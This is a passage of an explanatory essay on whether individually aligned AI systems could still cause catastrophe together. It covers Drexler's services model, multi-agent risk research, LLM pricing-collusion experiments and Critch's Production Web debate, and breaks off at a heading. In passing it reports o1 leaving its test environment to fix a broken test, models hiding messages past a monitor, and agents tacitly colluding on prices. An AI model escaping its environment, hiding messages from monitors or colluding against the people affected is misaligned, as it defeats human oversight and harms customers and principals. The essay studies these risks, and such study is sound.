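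A defender of the model can reply that this arrangement is easier to control than a unified agent, because a person can read the plan before the second system acts on it. That helps only if the builder wants to check the plan. Services that can cause harm might also arrive before the ones needed to defend against them, since designing a weapon may take only narrow technical skill, while working out how to protect a society from it may require much broader reasoning.

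### One leader could still own the services

Drexler says that automated R&D is compatible with both strong and weak centralization, so his services model does not forecast that many companies will share advanced AI. Many independent groups were doing AI research in 2019, and he thought this could continue. But he expected automation to increase the advantages of proprietary tools and large corporate resources. If those tools made progress accelerate steeply, wide gaps could open between competitors, and one leader could end up with the strongest capabilities. Elsewhere he accepts that such a gap could provide a decisive strategic advantage.

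The misreading probably comes from Drexler's separate claim that the world's total AI capacity will greatly exceed that of any single *system*, because developers can run any design many times and train it on different data for different purposes. But one company could own most of the resulting systems. A developer with a thousand specialized services and no general agent might still be far ahead of every rival.

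The model therefore changes premise 4 of the single-system picture but not premise 2. If the leading organization has obedient AI services, the future depends mainly on the goals of the people who run that organization. Drexler sees policy arguments for and against centralization. It could make AI easier to control, but dividing complementary capabilities among several organizations could make them more open with one another and more interdependent.

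### Would tools turn into agents anyway?

The idea of keeping AI as a tool is older than Drexler's report. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that a general AI could work like Google Maps, which compares routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete such tools.

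One is economic. As software gets faster, the person approving its decisions becomes the bottleneck. If that person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. Human judgment may also stop helping. In "advanced chess," where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly selected from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

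The other reason is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent, because it can decide which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. An agent can also behave as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

The argument about intelligence is weaker against Drexler's position than against Karnofsky's. A translation service can decide which sentences need more attention without having any goal beyond the translation, and Drexler's services include agents with limited tasks. The economic argument is harder to answer because companies have a reason to remove people from the process. Drexler replies that human leaders will want to keep control of strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed.

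Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, gave his main objection in Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

His example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he revised that impression as he wrote, drawing on conversations, reading and general knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Many tasks also use the same mental abilities, so it is efficient to put those abilities in one system. If developers kept the services separate, something would have to coordinate them on unfamiliar tasks, and a coordinator with broad knowledge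 and long-term plans might be a dangerous agent.

Ngo also expected businesses to remove people over time. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and might give the whole system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

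Ngo thought technical researchers should mostly work on agents even if services come first, although he was less confident of this. He expected somebody to build unified agents eventually, and thought they would be much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, which is more than the four and a half removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths. The numbers are illustrative, and the comparison is little help in judging which problem researchers can make progress on. Overall, he thought the services model might describe the early steps toward general AI well, but was worse for the period that worried him most.

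Alexander was more sympathetic but also unsure. Some tasks, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to require general reasoning. He didn't know whether an AI could have that ability without being an agent, or whether agents might be easier to train. He expected that people would eventually face pressure to build agents if they are more effective.

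### The model after large language models

A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. These models learn from huge amounts of text. When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he thought its abstract account still fitted quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services. Instead, one large language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could adapt it to a particular role with further training or written instructions.

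Drexler conceded that language models had shown a single system could have broad abilities, which significantly weakened his argument that general agents would be too complicated. He did not think this evidence was decisive. But he accepted that general agents might be reachable by a more direct route than he had believed, and that they seemed likely to be developed. He also worried that a model without goals of its own could play the part of an agent planning to conquer the world. He still saw no persuasive case for building powerful unified agents, and expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, power-seeking or malicious people.

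Developments since then have supported Drexler's account of recursive improvement better than his account of specialization. Companies sell AI largely as a service, and they generally train a model, test it and release it as a fixed version. They have automated AI research a piece at a time, and the research has sped up without any single system rewriting itself in isolation. METR guesses that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, which Drexler's three steps would lead us to expect. This also fits his warning about proprietary tools, since a developer can use its best models in its own research before anyone else has access to them.

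The forecast of many narrow systems has been inaccurate so far. In 2019 Alexander explained the model by observing that Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were different AIs, and he saw no reason to build one that did both jobs. Today a few general models do most of the tasks people give AI. Companies still specialize these models for particular uses, but the specialized versions usually share an underlying model. Ngo's point that unifying shared abilities would be efficient looks correct.

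These models also increasingly work as agents, carrying out many steps without a person approving each one. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say laboratories are making AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. They also argue that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, even if its developers want a docile tool. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

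Cases like this count against part of Drexler's argument about narrow goals, because the model went outside the boundaries of its environment to complete a limited task. They are not evidence that the model had a long-term goal of its own, which the classic takeover argument requires. Most AI agents in 2026 still work on tasks that a person or company has given them, and in that respect they resemble Drexler's services more than Bostrom's superintelligence. But the tasks are getting longer, and a limit on task length offers less protection as it rises.

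### General intelligence as a network

The idea that general intelligence could belong to a network has lasted longer than the expectation that the network's parts would be narrow. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) credit Drexler and develop the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that can do any task humans routinely do. The hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

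In their example, several agents produce a financial report. One coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze them. The economic case is similar to Drexler's. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialized agents and for software that directs work among them. Shared standards for communication between agents make such networks easier to build.

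Tomašev and colleagues are less confident than Drexler that the result will remain a set of services under human direction. A group of agents might act as a single entity whose aims differ from its members', as a corporation can. It might also become generally intelligent without anyone planning it or noticing at first, perhaps because somebody introduces a better coordinating program. They therefore propose several layers of protection, including rules for the markets where agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network and outside regulation. They suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions instead of interpreting the internals of one opaque system.

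Misalignment and concentration of power remain important in this scheme. Every agent still has to be individually aligned. The paper recommends measures to stop any agent, owner or group of agents from accumulating too much power and computing capacity, and warns that whoever controls the enforcement system could abuse it.

The hypothesis depends on individual models remaining uneven in ability. In support, Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. But if that limit grows tenfold a year, as METR estimates, it would reach 30 hours after one year, so a single model may become general before any network does. Tomašev and colleagues think research on groups of agents is needed in either case, because several general systems would also interact.

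They also note that the agents in a network may be copies of one base model, which could reduce misalignment among them. Sharing a base model could also weaken the checks Drexler relies on, because a system reviewing another's work is less useful if both tend to miss the same errors.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, discusses the patchwork hypothesis and identifies a gap between verifying each agent and ensuring that the whole system is safe. Its proposed remedies include monitoring for general abilities that emerge across the network and safety certification that doesn't disadvantage developers who comply.

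## What do multi-agent and multi-principal frameworks cover that aligning one system does not?

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and David Krueger of the University of Montreal set out a research agenda on how AI systems that are individually safe can be unsafe together, including when they work for people who want different things. They argued that human extinction could result from many systems interacting with one another and with people, as well as from a single system.

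### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger describe the relationship between people and AI as delegation. A principal wants something done and hands the task to a system. The principal may be one person, or an institution united enough to act like one. Counting principals first and systems second gives four cases:

| Case | Who delegates to what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One principal, one system | A person asks an assistant to book a flight |
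| Single/multi | One principal, several systems | A company runs a team of coding agents |
| Multi/single | Several principals, one system | Several governments control one system jointly |
| Multi/multi | Several principals, several systems | Rival firms use pricing agents in the same market |

People need three abilities in every case. Comprehension means understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction means conveying what it should do. Control means being able to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down.

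All three become harder as the number of owners and machines grows. A single owner can unplug a single machine, but multiple owners have to agree on who may unplug it, and unplugging one of many machines may achieve little. Critch and Krueger give the example of the internet, which has no owner and would be hard to shut down by legitimate means.

Much of the technical safety research before 2020 concerned single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger think this was a natural place to start, since getting a system to do what even one person wants is still difficult, and they expect progress on it to help with the other cases. But they do not expect single/single settings to last once AI is powerful, for four reasons:

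- Outsiders will want to own the system or share control of it, because it could affect them so much.
- Its creators may disagree about how to use it, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question.
- The creators can make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups will see what the system can do and try to reproduce it.

They call this the multiplicity thesis. Its claims about copies and imitators are weaker than its claims about owners. A developer with a large and growing lead might refuse to sell, and its rivals might not catch up in time, as predicted in premise 2 of the single-system picture. But multi-principal problems could arise even in a unipolar world, because a project with an unbeatable system would still have directors, investors, employees and a government, who might want different things from it.

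Critch and Krueger leave open whether society needs technical solutions to these problems in advance. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty banning chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices, or to the First World War, when generals had not adapted their tactics to the machine gun. Critch and Krueger recommend preparing in case the pessimist is right. The optimistic example also depends on having time to respond, and 14 years is long by the standards of recent AI progress.

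### Cooperation, and the ways it fails

Six months later, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a field of research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Most of them worked at DeepMind. They list four things that cooperation requires, and illustrate each with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding:** a car should be able to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
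- **Communication:** it should be able to warn the cars behind it about debris.
- **Commitment:** a driver might let another car into the lane if that car could credibly promise to keep moving across.
- **Institutions:** a city might set congestion charges that leave drivers as a whole better off.

A car could be perfectly aligned with its passenger and still lack all of these. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that cooperative skills can be used for harm. A group that cooperates well can exclude outsiders, and the ability to make credible promises is closely related to the ability to make credible threats.

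*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the fullest account of what can go wrong. It distinguishes three kinds of failure according to the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues tested this with pairs of GPT-3.5 models that had to make way for emergency vehicles. Without special training, the models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. In another test, one model had learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. These pairs failed in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each model followed its own convention correctly.

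Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. This covers war, lawsuits and overfishing. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as competing firms keeping prices high.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the agents' goals and could get worse as the agents become more capable.

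They also describe seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure:

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents cannot trust what others tell them | A good used car goes unsold because the buyer doubts the seller |
| Network effects | A small change or error spreads through connected agents | A false claim passes from agent to agent |
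| Selection pressures | Training or competition favors harmful traits | Users copy whichever aggressive agent earns most |
| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents that react to one another create feedback loops | Two simple pricing programs each end up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | Each side breaks a deal because it expects the other to |
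| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Several models each carry out one harmless-looking step of a cyberattack |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents give attackers new routes | A malicious instruction spreads like a computer worm |

Collusion is also a problem for alignment research. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, and they fail if the two cooperate against their overseers. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers asked a model to hide a message in ordinary text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got the message through undetected 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. Because the researchers told the models to do this, the result shows that they can but is little evidence of how often they would try. Still, it means a developer concerned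 only with aligning its own systems also needs to study how they interact.

### Two developers with obedient advisers

A simple game shows how aligned systems can produce a result that none of their principals wants. Two developers, A and B, each have a perfectly obedient AI adviser. Each must decide whether to be careful or fast in building its next system. The table gives the value of each outcome to the developers, with A's payoff first:

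| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's adviser looks for whatever is best for A. If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. Being fast is better either way, so the adviser rightly recommends it. B's adviser gives B the same advice for the same reason. Both developers are fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

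Neither adviser made a mistake or pursued a goal of its own, and both are already as obedient as possible, so better alignment would change nothing. An enforceable penalty would help. If a regulator imposes a penalty of *p* on any fast developer, a fast developer gets 4 − *p* against a careful rival and 1 − *p* against a fast one, while a careful developer still gets 3 and 0. Being careful is the better choice in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. If the regulator catches only a quarter of violations, *p* has to be greater than 4.

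Developers who face the same choice repeatedly might stay careful without a regulator. Suppose each is careful until the other is fast, and then is fast forever. A developer that is fast first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If it values each round at *δ* times the one before, it does at least as well by staying careful when 3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/3. But this works only if each developer can see what the other did and there is a later round. A developer that could win a decisive strategic advantage by being fast once would not have to fear retaliation.

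The example is limited as an argument against a misalignment-centered strategy because an adviser can do more than pick a move. It could tell its principal that both developers would gain from an agreement, and help negotiate and monitor one. Aligned AI might make such agreements much easier to reach, but they would still need enforcement, which an adviser cannot provide just by being obedient.

The meaning of "aligned" matters too. Hammond and colleagues use it, as here, for a system that acts on its principal's wishes, but they note that some writers use it for a system that does what is good more broadly. An adviser aligned in the broader sense might refuse to recommend being fast, but its owner could then replace it with a more obedient one.

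The advisers might also be copies of the same model. Each could then reason that the other will probably reach the same conclusion, so the choice is between 3 each and 1 each, and both should recommend caution. Some decision theorists accept this reasoning, while others reject it because one adviser's choice is only evidence about the other's and does not cause it.

The most important limit of the example is that it treats the disadvantage of being careful as fixed. If being careful means spending months aligning the next system, quicker alignment methods would reduce the advantage of being fast, as would evidence that a hastily built system would endanger its own developer. Suppose such evidence lowered the payoff for being fast against a careful rival from 4 to 2. Each developer would then prefer to be careful as long as it trusted the other to be careful, so the remaining problem would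 be trust. Although aligning the *advisers* further doesn't help here, research on aligning the systems under construction could make the dilemma less severe or remove it.

### One system with many principals

In the developers' game, both sides agree that 3 each is better than 1 each, but they have no way to hold each other to it. When several principals share one system, there may be nobody to restrain. But if they disagree about what the system should do, it cannot obey all of them, and someone has to decide how to combine their wishes. Economists call the study of methods for doing this social choice theory.

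Suppose three governments jointly own an AI system and have to decide whether it will work on medicine, energy or defense. Their preferences are:

| Government | Most preferred | Middle | Least preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medicine | Energy | Defense |
| B | Energy | Defense | Medicine |
| C | Defense | Medicine | Energy |

Two of the three governments prefer medicine to energy, two prefer energy to defense, and two prefer defense to medicine, so whatever the system does, a majority would rather it did something else. If the governments vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides what the system does, even if the system follows the result exactly.

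The difficulty extends beyond majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of a few reasonable conditions. Two of the conditions are that the method must work for any set of individual rankings and must not simply adopt one person's. Counting how strongly people feel avoids Arrow's result, but then someone has to compare that strength across people, and people have a reason to exaggerate.

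More capable AI could help the governments find a compromise, but it could not discover what they really want as a group if there is no such thing. Critch and Krueger point out that even individual preferences are ill-defined and can change. They focus on preventing extinction partly because people are more likely to agree on that than on what would benefit humanity.

They also suggest that joint oversight by varied groups could reduce the incentive to race. Sharing one system might therefore give developers a way out of the race. They would no longer have to enforce an agreement with each other, but they would have to agree on what the system is for.

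### Experiments with pricing agents

Researchers have begun to test how groups of language-model agents behave. If a failure would persist even when every agent served its own principal perfectly, the cause lies in how the agents interact.

Some of the clearest results are about prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximize its firm's long-run profit, but did not suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars, or mention that the competitor was also an AI. The agents could not communicate. After each round, they saw both prices and their own sales and profit, and wrote notes for the next round.

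In the original experiment, GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

Small changes in wording affected the prices that GPT-4 agents set. The agents set lower prices when their instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, though still above the competitive level. To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues restarted earlier runs partway through and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation.

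Aligning the agents better with the firms would not have prevented this, because the agents did what the firms asked and the firms made more money. The customers lost, and no agent was working for them. The game has the same structure as the one between the two developers, with cutting prices in place of moving fast. The threat of retaliation could keep developers careful, but here it keeps prices high, so whether cooperation is desirable depends on who else it affects.

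The effect is fragile, however. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar game, mainly with the open model DeepSeek-R1, and varied the competitors. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximize profit over a long period:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
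| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between firms usually weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) likewise found that prices ranged from nearly monopoly levels to fully competitive ones, depending on how firms deployed their agents.

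Keppo and colleagues also found that agents using GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. This remedy works on individual agents, but a firm that adopts it may give up profit, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. German gasoline stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues summarize, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. Those algorithms were not language models, but the incentive was the same.

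### Experiments with shared resources

Shared resources pose the opposite problem, because here people want the agents to cooperate. In GovSim, a set of tests from 2024, groups of agents fished in a lake, grazed animals on common land or managed pollution. If they took too much, the resource collapsed. Hammond and colleagues report that the best of 15 models kept the resource going only 54% of the time.

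Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies in three games, sometimes telling them to be selfish and sometimes to consider the group. The models then turned each strategy into a program. In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. In the collective risk game, at least half the players must contribute to avert a disaster. The third game is about a renewable resource such as a forest.

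The experiment then simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant, who tended to copy the model and instructions of users whose assistants earned more. After 2,000 generations, the groups achieved the following results, where 0% is the worst total payoff possible and 100% is the best:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
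| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish instructions took over in the large groups, where at most 19% of users still had assistants that considered the group. Each assistant followed the kind of instruction its user had chosen. This happened because users had an incentive to imitate whoever was doing best, and more obedient assistants would not remove that incentive.

The rules of the public goods game explain part of the effect of group size. Each contribution of 1 doubles in value and is then shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the contributor's loss rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. The group as a whole gains 1 in both cases. A game in which the contributor's loss stayed small as the group grew might have given a less pessimistic result.

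One of the failures looks like a result of poor strategy rather than selfish instructions. In the shared-resource game, groups of 64 assistants using Gemini achieved only about half of the possible payoff even when all of them were told to consider the group. A developer could find and fix this problem by testing its own model in large groups.

Agents that can make their own rules may still fail to save themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managed a fishery, proposed laws in the form of short computer programs and voted on them. In the hardest version, the fishery could not feed all five. The agents readily wrote laws that would have saved the group by removing some of its members, but they almost never passed them, even though they had the information and legal means to save the group. This is hard to call misalignment,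 since many people would want an AI to be reluctant to sacrifice anyone.

### Simulated markets and identical mistakes

Some bad outcomes in a group come from flaws in its individual members rather than from their interaction. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants bought services from AI sellers. The assistants chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Sellers in such a market would have more reason to respond quickly than to offer good quality or low prices.

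The harm spreads through the whole market, but it starts with assistants that fail to compare offers for their own users. The problem would go away if each assistant served its user well. The flaw is therefore in the individual agents, though it is probably a lack of competence rather than wrong goals.

Groups of agents can also fail because their members are too similar. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had copies of one model trade on the answers to forecasting questions. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one agent working alone.

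This happened because the copies tended to be wrong about the same questions. If *N* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. The correlation between copies was about 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 1.5.

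Using models from different developers may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods may be responsible.

Such figures can overstate how alike the models are. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, notes that models may agree simply because some questions are easy and others are hard. When something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common. Comparing the models with independent human forecasters on the same questions would better show how much of the correlation is specific to AI.

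Treating ten copies of an honest forecaster as ten independent opinions would be a mistake, even though none of the copies is misaligned. Similarity between agents also makes the alignment of individual models more important. If thousands of agents share one underlying model, a flaw in its goals could affect all of them at once, and a world with many agents would then have some of the dangers of a world with one.

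### What laboratory games cannot show about catastrophe

These experiments show that agents can do what their principals ask and still produce bad results together. They are much weaker evidence of how often this will happen outside the laboratory, because researchers choose games in which individual and group interests conflict, and they set the payoffs. The results can also depend heavily on details. In one market, adding two sellers cut prices from 36% above the competitive level to 3% above it.

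The simplifications could bias the results in either direction. Willis and colleagues gave their agents only two possible actions and no way to communicate or build a reputation, two of the main ways people avoid such traps. Their simulated users could switch assistants freely and cared only about payoffs. To save money, the researchers used small models at low reasoning effort. They present their findings as signs of possible risk, not forecasts.

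A simulation may not contain the behavior it is supposed to test. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) examined a simulated market in which rules for AI sellers seemed to work very well. The result depended largely on how the researchers set up the agents, and giving sellers a stronger incentive to seek profit did not consistently increase their profits. The simulation's exact figures for prices and welfare were therefore not good evidence about the rules.

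Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from games about simulated fisheries or markets. To threaten human survival, a failure would have to spread widely, do damage that people could not reverse, and continue after they had noticed it. The games mostly leave out governments, courts and the agents' owners, who would all have chances to intervene. They also leave out weapons, factories and control of infrastructure, which might make real failures far worse. The arguments that interactions among obedient systems could cause extinction still rely mainly on scenarios, such as Critch's later "Production Web" stories about automated companies.

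## Could individually aligned systems still cause a catastrophe together?

Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several short stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person or machine is to blame. In the long discussion that followed on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman argued that the stories work only if the AI systems in them are misaligned.

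### The Production Web

In the main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies turn it into management assistants, which study a business's cash flow, communications and staff relations, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all their work, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind.

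The most automated companies make deals faster than the rest, so they trade more and more with one another. Together with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies. The workers get generous retirement packages, and everyone can buy plenty of cheap goods.

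The companies stop using human-run banks because they are too slow, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The courts are little help, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines do not need, until nobody can survive.

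### Why the order of automation does not matter

Critch calls what drives this story a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to continue toward the same outcome even when disturbed, and agent-agnostic because the outcome doesn't depend much on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. The easiest way to keep one person from going may be to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

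Critch then rewrites the Production Web with the steps in a different order. In one version, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep their customers, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries attract business with looser rules, and the others either relax theirs or become less important.

People lose control in every version, because competition rewards whoever removes the next slow human step. Whether a company automates its engineers or its managers first, it can gain by automating the other group next, so it ends up fully automated.

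If the process is robust in this way, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little, since a competitor would take its place. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as giving individual systems strong preferences against human extinction.

The stories describe what such a process would be like, but they are not evidence that the real economy works this way. Critch wrote all the versions and gave them the same ending. One reader objected that Critch assumes companies always make the most efficient change, when large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist the changes. The version with regulators also requires every important country to give way.

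Critch applies the idea to weapons in a story called "Flash War." Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether the machines launch the weapons or people launch them after a false warning. More reliable detectors would make such a war less likely, but the danger also comes from each country's reliance on threats. This is a structural risk, meaning harm that comes from the incentives and relations among actors rather than from one faulty or malicious actor.

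### At which decision do the shareholders lose out?

Christiano agreed that competition would push companies to automate and invest heavily, but he didn't see why this would hurt their owners. A company with aligned AI would also automate fully, trade with the production web and produce as efficiently as it could, then use the proceeds for its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. If the AI foresaw a disaster it couldn't prevent alone, it would tell the board. Christiano asked Critch which decision an aligned chief executive would make differently.

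Kosoy similarly objected that the management assistants are simply not aligned with their users. Critch's own text gives this reading some support. It describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters that training had tuned to produce profitable business practices, which sounds like ordinary misalignment.

Critch replied by describing how a board might lose control of its automated chief executive. At first the board meets with the AI regularly and corrects decisions it doesn't like. But the meetings slow the company down, and rivals have stopped holding them, so the board tells the AI to act without checking in. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to, partly because antitrust law gets in the way. The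 boards are in the same position as the two developers whose obedient advisers both recommend being fast.

Christiano answered that this chief executive is misaligned. Alignment research is meant to prevent AIs that keep their owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the owners really want, as well as AIs that behave well only when somebody can check.

He seems right about the end of the story, where the companies carry on after everybody wants them to stop, but the middle is less clear. A board that gives broad instructions and takes no further questions leaves thousands of trade-offs undecided, including some it has never thought about. An AI could make a reasonable guess about each one, and the company could still end up somewhere the board would not have chosen. This is much less dangerous if the board can still change course, and an aligned AI would help it do so.

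The two also disagreed about how much a company gives up by looking after people. Christiano thought it was extremely little. In his example, the average saver reinvests 99% of income and someone else reinvests 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second person's share would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, that person's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so the share falls by only 31%.

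Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run. He worried about the early advantage companies could get by ignoring human values, particularly by making decisions faster. Christiano's example is about spending, so it doesn't settle how large that advantage would be.

Human supervision sets a company back far more in the long run if it slows growth every year than if it causes a single delay. Suppose an unsupervised company grows by 60% a year. A rival that pauses for three months to check its AI and then grows at the same rate will always be about 11% smaller. A rival whose board meetings reduce its growth to 50% a year will be about half the size after ten years and a seventh of the size after 30. These growth rates are invented, but Critch's argument depends on something like the second case, and on AI being unable to greatly reduce the slowdown from supervision.

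### Small errors in a million decisions

Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He thinks of it as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable, and errors are independent, the chance that a million decisions will all be acceptable is 0.9999 to the millionth power, or about 4 in 10^44.

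The arithmetic is correct, but independence is not a fair assumption for AI systems. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, as they did in the simulated forecasting market. Suppose the million decisions fall into 100 groups, and the decisions in each group are either all right or all wrong. The chance that every decision is right is then 0.9999^100, or about 99%. If all million decisions are right or wrong together, it is 99.99%. Correlation therefore makes a perfect record far more likely, but it also makes any failure larger.

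Critch's figure also counts one bad decision as a complete failure. At his error rate, a million decisions would include about 100 bad ones on average. If people or other AI systems could find and correct 99.9% of errors, and errors were independent, the chance of correcting all of them would be about 90%. The figure is a good warning against treating a small error rate as zero, but it is not an estimate of risk.

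It matters more whether later decisions correct earlier mistakes or build on them. Critch considered whether a sufficiently well-aligned system might become better aligned over time, but he doubted this would happen from a wide range of starting points. Christiano did not object to treating alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought the companies in the story were not even approximately aligned with their shareholders.

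### Could aligned systems arrange the cooperation?

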